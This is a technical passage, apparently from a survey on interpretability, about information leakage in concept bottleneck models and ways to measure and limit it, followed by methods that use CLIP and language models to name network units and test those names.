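The true concept value doesn't help predict the label, because each value occurs equally often with both labels. But the concept predictor's four probabilities differ, so a flexible label predictor can learn that 0.27 and 0.88 mean label 1. The concept predictor wasn't trained to keep this information, but its scores retain it because they preserve some of the data's layout.

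### One knee concept that does the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues gave the first clear evidence of leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They retrained Koh and colleagues' knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck, once for each of the ten signs of arthritis. For comparison, they trained a label predictor on the true value of the same concept, which they call a concept oracle. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted grade, with averages calculated from their ten single-concept results.

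| Model | Error with one concept: average | Error with one concept: range | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept was nearly as accurate as one with ten, and its error was close to the 0.441 that Koh and colleagues reported for an ordinary network. Predicting the grade from the tenth concept alone gave an error of 0.80 with the concept's true value and 0.44 with the joint model's predicted value. The predicted value should describe a single sign, but it must therefore carry much of the network's information about the grade. This is an extreme test, because leakage improves accuracy most when a model has only one concept, and the same models probably leak less with all ten.

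Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential models as similar to the oracle. However, the sequential models had lower error for nine concepts and equal error for the tenth, which fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that sequential models leak too. Leakage may not explain all of that advantage, because the independent model also had lower error than the oracle on six concepts. The independent model uses the oracle's label predictor, so it cannot have learned to exploit leaked information.

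Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to see which pixels determined the prediction of a bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the legs. They acknowledge that heat maps may be poorly suited to this purpose. Independent models showed the same result, and their concept predictors never receive the species label, so the label loss can't explain it. A more likely cause is Koh and colleagues' majority vote, which ties the concept labels to the species. A concept predictor can therefore rely on the wrong part of the picture even if its training doesn't reward leakage.

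### Concepts that have nothing to do with the label

Mahinpei and colleagues tested sequential training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". The remaining images were half odd and half even, so a label predictor given only the true concept values could do no better than 50% accuracy, but the CBM reached 69%.

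The gain was traced to the layout of the data. The outputs for "is a 4" and "is a 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and a classifier given only that position got 86% right.

Leakage can occur even when the concepts have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a boundary an image fell on. They then trained models to classify the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 as odd or even.

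| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with 0/1 concept values | Accuracy with predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a CBM's concepts are relevant to its task. The rise in the middle column does not count as leakage under Makonnen and colleagues' definition, because those models received only 0s and 1s and the information lies in the concept values themselves. The answers to a long list of arbitrary yes-or-no questions can together describe an image well.

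The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task with two input features and three concepts, predicting the label from the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model that passed on raw outputs reached 95.9%, and the same model with its outputs squeezed between 0 and 1 reached 89.5%.

Lockhart and colleagues followed this up by comparing rounded and unrounded concept values. Their label predictor takes a vote among the three most similar training examples, so the results do not depend on how well a second network trains.

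| Test | Rounded values | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the label (the four clusters) | 49.5% | 85.6% |
| Concept absent from every example | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| Odd or even, concepts "3" and "4", no 3s or 4s in the data | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| Odd or even, concepts "3" and "4", all ten digits | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| Concept undecidable whenever the label is 0 | 51.9% | 99.7% |

In the row with all ten digits, expected accuracy without leakage is 60%, because the two concepts determine the answer for two digits and guessing is right on half of the other eight. Leakage adds less than five points to that, far less than in the cluster tests.

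In the last row's test, the examples with label 0 lie where nobody could tell whether the concept is present, so a probability near 0.5 is a sign of label 0. Lockhart and colleagues consider this a legitimate use of uncertainty and want to keep it. Under Makonnen and colleagues' formula it counts as leakage, because the probability gives information about the label and the true concept value gives none. Lockhart and colleagues have a good case, since a radiologist who hears that a bone spur is impossible to make out has learned something true about the x-ray. The formula cannot distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a hidden signal, so a positive value is a reason to check how the probabilities are distributed.

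### Leakage from one concept into another

In the tests so far, concept values carried extra information about the label. Parisini and colleagues call this concepts-task leakage. They distinguish it from interconcept leakage, where one concept's value carries extra information about another concept.

An experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows both. Each example came from three independent random numbers. The three concepts were whether each number is positive, and the label was whether at least two of them are. A joint model received labels for only the first two concepts. The true values of these two allow at most 75% accuracy, because they determine the label when they agree but give no information about it when they differ. The model exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept values also predicted the sign of the third number, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75, where 0.5 is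 chance.

Leakage occurred even when the model had all three concepts and so had no missing information to make up for. Each concept's value predicted the other two with an area under the curve of 0.63 to 0.67, although the concepts were independent. This distorts explanations, because a concept looks more important than it is when its value also carries information about the others. It also affects concept intervention, because a person who corrects one concept also removes any information its value carried about the others.

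Parisini and colleagues suggest that when one concept is hard to predict, a model might also encode its information in another concept's value, as a backup for the label predictor.

### Scores for leakage

Concept accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on computer-drawn shapes, one with a λ of 0.1 and one with 0.01. Both had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers replaced all predicted concept values with the true ones, the model with a λ of 0.1 matched the label accuracy of a predictor trained on true values, while the model with a λ of 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short. That model's concept predictions were correct after rounding, but its label predictor relied on differences that rounding removes.

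This test is useful as an alarm, but a model can pass it and still leak. Parisini and colleagues therefore propose two scores based on mutual information *I*, which measures how much one variable tells about another. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

In the digit example, this is (1 − 0.11)/1 = 0.89. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how much two predicted concepts tell about each other with how much the true concepts do:

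ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ)/√(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ)*H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ)/√(*H*(*c*ᵢ)*H*(*c*ⱼ)))

Subtracting the true value matters because real concepts overlap. A bird with a black wing often has a black tail, so a model that reflects this overlap isn't leaking. Both scores are then averaged over the concepts.

To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained models with different amounts of leakage on eight datasets or versions of datasets, and correlated each score with the accuracy shortfall after full correction. CTL's correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and all eight were statistically significant. ICL's ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, with five significant. They ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, with three significant, for an older measure, the oracle impurity score, which uses small networks trained to predict each concept from the other concepts' values. The oracle impurity score was also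 well above zero even for models that pass on only 0s and 1s. CTL is clearly the better measure, but in its weakest result, on photographs of skin lesions, it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall.

CTL and Makonnen and colleagues' quantity agree in the digit example but not in general. For a single concept,

*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*) = *I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) − *I*(*y*; *c* | *ĉ*)

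The last term is the information about the label that the true concept carries and the predicted concept has lost. If a model recognises 3s so badly that it loses the 0.11 bits they carry about the label, but leaks 0.11 bits of other information about it, its CTL is 0. CTL also measures only one concept at a time. Suppose two concept values each vary slightly and independently, and the label is "odd" exactly when one of them is raised and the other is not. Neither value alone carries information about the label, so CTL and ICL are both 0, although the pair determines the label. Makonnen and colleagues' measure would detect this leakage because it covers all concept values together.

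Their measure is harder to estimate. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then take the difference in average loss. On artificial data with a controlled leak, reducing the leak lowered the estimate in nearly all settings. However, the size of the estimate depended on the type of classifier, and in their smallest setting some estimates were negative, which is impossible for information. This can happen if the classifier with more inputs learns less well. The estimates are suitable for ranking models tested with the same classifier, but less suitable as measurements in bits.

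### What the scores miss

*Measuring What Matters* computed CTL and ICL for four kinds of model on synthetic robots, which the models had to sort into two types by their body parts. The four were an ordinary CBM; concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a vector instead of one number; ProbCBMs, which use a probability distribution; and energy-based models (ECBMs). The benchmark also tests whether a model relies on hidden information, using an intervention that replaces some of its concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. If the model used only the yes or no, its accuracy would not change.

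| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy after supplying the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

(The leakage scores come from a single training run, and the last column covers only the robots that the test intervened on.)

The ECBM's scores indicate almost no leakage. They correctly show that its concept values carry little extra information, but they don't measure whether the label depends on those values. Until somebody corrects a concept, the ECBM predicts the label from its encoding of the image and does not use its concept values. The six-point drop occurs because an intervention switches the model to predicting from its concepts.

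The ordinary CBM shows the opposite error. Its CTL is above zero, but supplying its own answers changed nothing, probably because its label predictor receives values that are already rounded, so the information leaked in the probabilities never reaches it.

The CEM falls between these cases. In this test, 40% of the robots had a type of foot that was missing from both the training images and the concept list. Linear probes fitted to the CEM's vectors for these robots predicted whether the foot was pointy or flat with at least 99% accuracy. Probes fitted to the training robots were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new feet, and the CEM's label predictor made little use of the information.

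The same test helps explain why correct interventions sometimes lower accuracy. When *Measuring What Matters* used concept labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, replacing a CBM's concept predictions with the true values lowered accuracy by 14.7 points on the robots concerned. Rounding the CBM's own predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from discarding the leaked information, whatever value replaces it.

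## Can leakage be removed, and should it be?

Most remedies for leakage give the label predictor less information. Mahinpei and colleagues warned in 2021 that the obvious fixes don't fully work. Later, stricter fixes usually reduce accuracy when the concept list is short, which has led to an argument for keeping some leakage.

### Passing on only 0 or 1

A hard CBM rounds each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. In a group of mutually exclusive concepts, such as wing colours, it sets the most probable one to 1 and the others to 0. In the odd-or-even example, the probabilities 0.02 and 0.05 both become 0, so the label predictor can no longer distinguish a 7 from an 8.

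In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the drop in performance on the bird photographs and on 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species. They trained each model once with the full concept list and once with a small random subset of it. The stochastic CBM in the table also passes on 0s and 1s, but it models how concepts depend on each other.

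| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

(The ordinary network needs no concepts, so its drop of almost four points between the bird columns probably comes from differences in training.)

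Hard concepts barely reduce accuracy with full lists, but with short lists they reduce it by 17 and 24 points, for different reasons. The nine animal concepts support only 76.2% accuracy even when every value is correct, so a model that relies on them alone must be less accurate than the ordinary network. The 22 bird concepts would support 84.9%, more than the ordinary network achieves, so the hard bird model loses accuracy mainly because it gets some concept values wrong. With so few concepts, one wrong value can point to another species, and rounding discards how uncertain the value was.

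Hard concepts help with interventions. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) found that correcting many concepts could increase an ordinary CBM's error. Models that pass on 0s and 1s and account for dependence between concepts responded better to corrections.

Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, which Lockhart and colleagues want to keep. They instead use Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random units switched off and estimates uncertainty from the variation in its outputs. They report that the resulting soft values contain no leaked information.

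### Dependent concepts and a side channel

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the accuracy gap between hard and soft concepts to a concept list that may leave out information the task needs and a concept predictor that may be too simple.

A simple concept predictor treats each concept separately. Suppose a backlit bird is equally likely to have black wings and a black tail or brown wings and a brown tail. If the predictor draws a 0 or 1 for each part separately, half of its draws mix the colours. Havasi and colleagues instead use an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts one after another based on the earlier ones, so a draw with black wings also has a black tail. The label predictor still receives only 0s and 1s, but many draws together preserve which combinations are plausible.

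Stochastic CBMs do the same with a joint normal distribution over all concept scores. When a person corrects the wing colour, the model also updates its prediction for the tail. In Marcou and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for the full bird list and by about one point or less for the short lists, but modelling dependence can't add concepts that are missing from a list.

To handle missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of extra values without concept labels that the label predictor receives alongside the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues had described a similar design, the hybrid CBM. With the extra values, the named concepts no longer need to carry unlisted information. However, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that such values are hard to interpret and may overlap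 with the known concepts.

A wide channel can also make the concepts nearly irrelevant. When Marcou and colleagues gave a model 500 extra variables and trained it in the usual way, correcting its concepts barely changed its accuracy. With 20 extra variables, corrections still improved accuracy.

### Confining leakage to a few branches of a tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo use a decision tree as the label predictor, which sorts examples by yes-or-no tests until they reach a leaf that gives the label. They first train the tree on the true concept values, which are 0 or 1. They then try to split the examples at each leaf further, using the predicted probabilities of the concepts tested on the way there. Both steps require the same minimum number of examples per leaf, so a new split shows that the probabilities contain information that the true values don't.

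One leaf contained both red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, which the available concepts couldn't separate. The extra split tests whether the predicted probability of "solid breast pattern" is above 70%, as it tends to be for the red-headed species. Anyone who reads the tree can see where the leakage occurs and which concept carries it.

The drop in entropy at such a split measures the leak. Suppose a leaf has 30 birds of each of two species, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the split puts 27 and 3 on one side and 3 and 27 on the other, 0.47 bits remain, so 0.53 bits leaked. In a real test on three handwritten digits, 3 of the tree's 15 leaves could use leaked information. The largest leak, 0.23 bits, raised accuracy in its leaf from 44.9% to 57.7%. With probabilities from a jointly trained model, the leak in the same leaf was 0.97 bits and accuracy reached 80.7%.

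On the bird data, with 45 of the 112 concepts, the hard tree was 46.5% accurate, the extended tree 47.4%, and a tree that could use probabilities everywhere 55.6%. Confining the leakage therefore loses most of the accuracy it adds, at least for sequential models. The total leakage shrank as the list of concepts grew.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's main experiments don't cover interventions, but the woodpecker leaf suggests that interventions could cause a problem. Both species reached the leaf by the same path, so they have the same true value for "solid breast pattern". If a person enters that value and the extra split uses it, both species land on the same side, because the correction removes the difference that the split relied on.

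### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues point out that CBM training requires each concept value to predict its concept but doesn't stop the value from carrying other information. Their minimal CBM adds a penalty on *I*(*z*; *x* | *c*), the information that a concept's value *z* carries about the image *x* beyond what the concept *c* provides.

For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty amounts to the squared distance between the value and a target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training therefore pulls the values for all images without the concept towards −3. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the odd-or-even example, the two raw scores were about −3.9 and −2.9. With this noise, the best cut-off between them would sort a single noisy value correctly only 69% of the time, and the penalty would push the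 scores closer together.

To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept list. They estimated what share of the uncertainty about these properties a model's internal values removed, beyond what the listed concepts explain. The table gives this share and the label accuracy for MPI3D (images of objects whose shape the model has to recognise), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and the bird dataset.

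| Model | MPI3D: hidden information | Accuracy | CIFAR-10: hidden information | Accuracy | Birds: hidden information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
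| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D the penalty removes all the hidden information, and accuracy drops sharply because the listed concepts contain little information about shape. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard lower accuracy as a defect, since it shows that the model relies less on unlisted information. That interpretation is fair for MPI3D, but on CIFAR-10 the strong penalty lowers accuracy by more than three points and removes hardly any hidden information. The researchers acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied images.

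Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, especially when only some of the concepts were corrected. On the animal photographs, where every method retained little hidden information, all responded about equally well.

### Do concept embedding models leak more?

A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". It mixes them according to the predicted probability that the concept is present, so a probability of 0.8 gives 0.8 times the first vector plus 0.2 times the second. Both vectors vary from image to image and can contain information beyond the listed concepts. If a person corrects the concept to "present", the model uses the first vector alone, and any extra information in that vector still reaches the label predictor.

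CEMs largely avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with a short concept list. In Marcou and colleagues' tests, they were 64.8% accurate with 22 bird concepts and 91.9% accurate with nine animal concepts, about the same as an ordinary network.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the vectors' greater capacity increases leakage. Their measurements support this for MPI3D and CIFAR-10 but not for the birds. On the animals and a second set of simple scenes, CEMs leaked slightly less than ordinary CBMs. CEMs also retained about twice as much information irrelevant to the label in both datasets where the researchers could test this. The claim is therefore plausible as a tendency, but the amount of leakage depends heavily on the data.

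### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, which means that *I*(*y*; *x* | *c*), the information the image gives about the label beyond the concepts, is above zero. A leak-free model can't use that information, and people are unlikely to accept a much less accurate model. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to allow leakage that meets two conditions and calls it benign:

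- Sufficiency: the part of the representation that isn't aligned with concepts, *r*, holds all the missing information, so *I*(*y*; *r* | *c*) ≈ *I*(*y*; *x* | *c*).
- Localisation: what each concept adds about the label is in the part of the representation that a correction changes.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested leaky models on the bird dataset with the concept list cut to 22. CEMs trained with simulated corrections and hybrid CBMs with few extra units responded to corrections about as well as an independent CBM, or better. Hybrid CBMs with 500 extra units, joint CBMs that pass on raw scores, and CEMs trained without simulated corrections barely responded or got worse. With all 112 concepts, corrections improved every model, but they helped these last three types less than the independent CBM, and they helped the CEMs trained without simulated corrections very little.

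Two things seem to make the difference. A correction must not overwrite the leaked information, and training must include corrections. CEMs normally train with a random quarter of their concepts set to the true values. Espinosa Zarlenga generalises this with an extra term in the training loss,

*L*ᵢₙₜ = average label loss after every concept has been set to its true value

With this term, the hybrid CBM with 500 extra units responded strongly to corrections. Before any correction, it was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for the independent CBM, and the two predicted the concepts almost equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that this is because training favours simple solutions. During training, the true concept values always appear in the same units, so the simplest solution is for the label predictor to use those values and for the extra units to carry the information the concepts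 lack. This hypothesis fits the results.

As evidence that the leaky model still uses concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the hybrid CBM's five largest label weights for each species with those of an independent CBM. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent CBMs trained from different starting weights. Without *L*ᵢₙₜ, the figure was 2.0. But the comparison leaves out most of the 500 unnamed units. If five concepts each add 2 to a score and 500 unnamed units each add 0.05, the unnamed units contribute 25 and the concepts 10, yet no unnamed unit appears in the top five.

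Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with *L*ᵢₙₜ but no concept loss, and it also learned to respond to corrections. The neurons chosen for the corrections predicted their concepts only moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. This shows how effective *L*ᵢₙₜ is, but also that a good response to corrections is weak evidence that the model's uncorrected predictions depend on the concepts.

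Leaked information may include shortcuts, such as a bird's usual background. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this worry legitimate but says it applies to all neural networks. However, Koh and colleagues' CBMs did better than a standard network when the backgrounds changed, and adding a wide unnamed channel could remove that advantage.

### When a correct correction makes the label worse

*L*ᵢₙₜ covers the case where someone corrects every concept, but in practice people correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that setting a concept to its true value can do harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

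In an example like the one in their proof, the label is *y* = *c* + 3*u*, where *c* is a listed concept and *u* an unlisted one, each 0 or 1. The unnamed channel *z* is 1 if the predicted concept *ĉ* differs from *u*, and 0 otherwise. The label predictor recovers *u* by comparing *ĉ* with *z*. Suppose *c* = 1 and *u* = 1, so *y* = 4, but the model wrongly predicts *ĉ* = 0.

| | *ĉ* | *z* | Recovered *u* | Predicted label | Error |
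|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The correction repairs the concept but distorts what the label predictor infers from *z*. Verghese and colleagues prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large, but only if *u* gets an ever larger weight in the label. Their proof is a concrete example of Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier point that benign leakage alone doesn't make a model respond well to corrections, because the label predictor matters too.

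To find out how common the harm is, the researchers drew 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and trained hybrid CBMs on each. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and tracked the average label loss. Without *L*ᵢₙₜ, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.020 on average. With *L*ᵢₙₜ, full correction lowered it slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was still higher at some point than before any correction.

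They therefore repeatedly pick a random set of concepts to treat as already corrected, plus one more to correct, and add a second term that penalises any rise in the loss from that extra correction. This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Label accuracy stayed close to 78% in all three versions, while errors in the concept values rose a little.

These shares overstate the problem, since an order counts as harmful even if the loss rises only a little. The largest rise along the way averaged 0.0054 with *L*ᵢₙₜ alone and 0.0004 with both terms. But these are averages over many photographs, and the error could be much larger for a person correcting a single photograph. Harm tended to be greater when the lists were less complete.

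Verghese and colleagues suspect that corrections create combinations of concept values that never occurred in training. This can happen even when the concept list is complete, for example when someone corrects a bird's wing colour but leaves a related wrong value unchanged.

### A residual channel that follows the corrections

In the example, the harm arises because *z* stays the same when *ĉ* changes. Marcou and colleagues' residual stochastic CBM updates the unnamed variables as well. It predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores and the residual scores, including how they vary together. When a person sets the concept scores to new values *s*, the average residual scores move from *μ*ᵣ to

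*μ*ᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (*s* − *μ*꜀)

where *μ*꜀ holds the predicted concept scores, Σ꜀꜀ their covariance, and Σᵣ꜀ the covariance between residuals and concepts. If a concept has a predicted score of −1, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a residual variable, correcting the score to 3 raises the residual score by 0.5 × 4 = 2.

In the example with *u*, such an update would undo the damage only if the covariance were positive for images with *u* = 0 and negative for images with *u* = 1. The model estimates a separate covariance for each image, so it could in principle learn this.

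The residual model, trained with a version of *L*ᵢₙₜ, was 68.2% accurate with 22 bird concepts and 91.8% accurate with nine animal concepts, much more accurate than the hard and stochastic CBMs. Its accuracy exceeded 90% when all 22 bird concepts were set to their true values. It also did better than a CEM when only a few concepts were corrected, and it still responded to corrections with 500 residual variables.

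It is unclear how much of this comes from updating the residual. The main comparisons vary the training loss but don't include an otherwise identical model with a fixed residual. Marcou and colleagues also note that the learned covariance between concepts and residuals may be small, in which case a correction would hardly change the residual.

### What does a partial explanation claim?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are useful, and that with an incomplete concept list even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. The first point is reasonable, but the second needs qualifying. A hard CBM's label depends only on the 0s and 1s assigned to the listed concepts, so those values account for everything the label predictor used, even if an expert would have used more. They don't explain how the model got those values from the image.

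When a model also has an unnamed channel, the explanation shows only how the concepts affected the label while that channel stayed fixed. Two photographs with identical concept values can get different labels, and the concepts can't explain the difference. A person who corrects a concept also can't be sure of the effect without checking the new label.

If the label predictor is a weighted sum of concepts and unnamed residual variables, each class score splits exactly into a part from the concepts and a part from the residual variables, so a report can give the size of each. For a woodpecker photograph, the chosen species might lead the runner-up by 2.0 points, with 0.5 from the concepts and 1.5 from the residual variables. This split shows which variables the predictor used, but it doesn't show whether the concept list covers the same information, because the residual variables may partly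 duplicate the concepts.

Accuracy gives a rough lower bound on how much a model uses information outside its concept list. Marcou and colleagues' nine-concept residual model was 91.8% accurate on animals, while a linear classifier given the true values of those concepts reached 76.2%. Unless a nonlinear classifier could do much better with those nine values, at least 15 points of the model's accuracy depend on information outside the list. This comparison gives no bound for the uncorrected bird model, because its 68.2% accuracy is below the 84.9% that its concepts would support.

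Ragkousis and Parbhoo's trees measure leakage in bits for each branch, which is more useful to someone asking about a particular group of cases. Leakage is hardest to report for CEMs, because each vector mixes its concept with any other information it carries, and the class score has no separate part that comes from outside the named concepts.

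## Does letting a language model write the dictionary remove its limits?

A longer concept list would help a bottleneck model that has too few concepts and an analyst whose unit matches no concept in the dictionary. With dissection, TCAV and the original CBMs, every new concept requires labelled images. Image-text models such as CLIP (2021) removed that requirement. CLIP learned from a very large number of images paired with text. One part of it turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training made the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. CLIP can therefore score how well a photograph matches "bedside lamp" even if nobody has labelled any images with that concept.

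### Naming units from a list of 20,000 words

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used these scores in place of Broden's pixel labels. Their method first has CLIP score every probe image against each of the 20,000 most common English words, and converts the scores for an image *x* into probabilities *p*(*t*|*x*) over the words *t*. It then runs the network under study on the same images and averages each unit's activation map to get one number per image. Finally, it gives unit *k* the word with the highest value of

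score(*k*, *t*) = Σ ln(1 − *w*ₖ(*x*) · (1 − *p*(*t*|*x*))) − ln *p̄*(*t*)

The weight *w*ₖ(*x*) is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, falls to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. If a word doesn't fit the top image at all, its score drops by 6.2, compared with only 3.5 for the hundredth image, so one odd image doesn't rule out a good word. The last term measures how well the word fits the layer's units on average, which keeps the method from giving every unit the same vague word.

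Oikarinen and Weng tested their method, CLIP-Dissect, on output units, whose correct names are the class names. On a ResNet18 trained on Places365, it found the exact name for 58.1% of the 267 output units whose class is in Broden. Network dissection found it for 43.8%, even though, unlike CLIP-Dissect, it had Broden's labels. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while network dissection took more than four hours.

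The choice of word list still affects the labels. When the list was the 1,000 ImageNet class names, 95% of the output units of an ImageNet network got exactly the right name. The average similarity between a unit's label and its true name (identical texts score 1) was 0.97 with that list, 0.53 with the 20,000 words, and 0.42 with either 3,000 common words or Broden's vocabulary. A list of single words also has no entry for names such as "sea lion".

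The images no longer have to show the concept either. With a collection of small photographs that included no dogs, CLIP-Dissect gave the right breed to 46 of 118 dog units, because some images resemble a breed more than others do. Dissection can't do this, since a concept missing from the images always gets an IoU of 0. But the other 72 units got a wrong breed or something else, and an analyst who didn't already know the right breeds couldn't have told which labels to trust.

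Hidden units have no known correct label, so Oikarinen and Weng asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate whether a label matched a unit's ten most activating images. The method's labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, and randomly chosen words averaged 2.61. The method ignores where in the image a unit activates, and it often names an object instead of one of its properties. It labelled a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra", and one that probably detects blue "underwater".

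### Describing units in free text

MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, does not use a predefined list of concepts. They trained a model on people's descriptions of the images that most activate certain units, to write descriptions for other units. To avoid generic descriptions, MILAN compares how likely a description is for a unit's images with how likely it is in general.

A language model's vocabulary still comes from the descriptions it learned from. Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN's output was sometimes very accurate but often too general, such as "vehicles" for a bus unit. A version of MILAN trained only on units from scene classifiers had trouble with concepts like spiders in an ImageNet network.

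Multimodal language models can now name learned concepts without special training. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, GPT-4.1 writes a short name for a learned direction after seeing ten images that activate it, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't. The paper treats the name as a hypothesis. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images for each name, and the bottleneck model learns the concept from those labels. A few of the names for moles mentioned skin tone, probably because the highlighting drew attention to the skin around the mole.

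### Testing a label with generated images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a unit's label by using an image generator to make 50 pictures from it, then passing them through the network along with ordinary control images. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control image does. If the generated pictures produce activations of 3 and 5, and the control images 1, 2 and 4, the generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83.

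On output units, the true class names scored 0.98 to 0.99 and random names 0.44 to 0.49, so the test can separate good labels from bad ones. Kopf and colleagues then applied the test to 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. They included INVERT, which searches a fixed list of image labels and picks the one the unit distinguishes best.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
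| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's labels did little better than random ones, partly because a label like "similar patterns" is hard for the generator to draw. More surprisingly, INVERT's fixed list matched or beat the open list of 20,000 words in five of the six networks. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC, the same measure the test uses. But those five networks also learned from class labels much like the ones on its list. The open list did much better on DINO, which learned without labels. This is only one network, but the result fits the idea that a fixed list works best for networks trained on the same vocabulary.

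A high CoSy score doesn't prove that a label is right, because CoSy tests whether the labelled thing activates the unit but not whether other things do too. For example, pictures of zebras would strongly activate a stripe unit, so the label "zebra" would score highly. Scores were lower in early layers, where units tend to respond to patterns that are hard to put into words.

### Bottleneck models with generated lists

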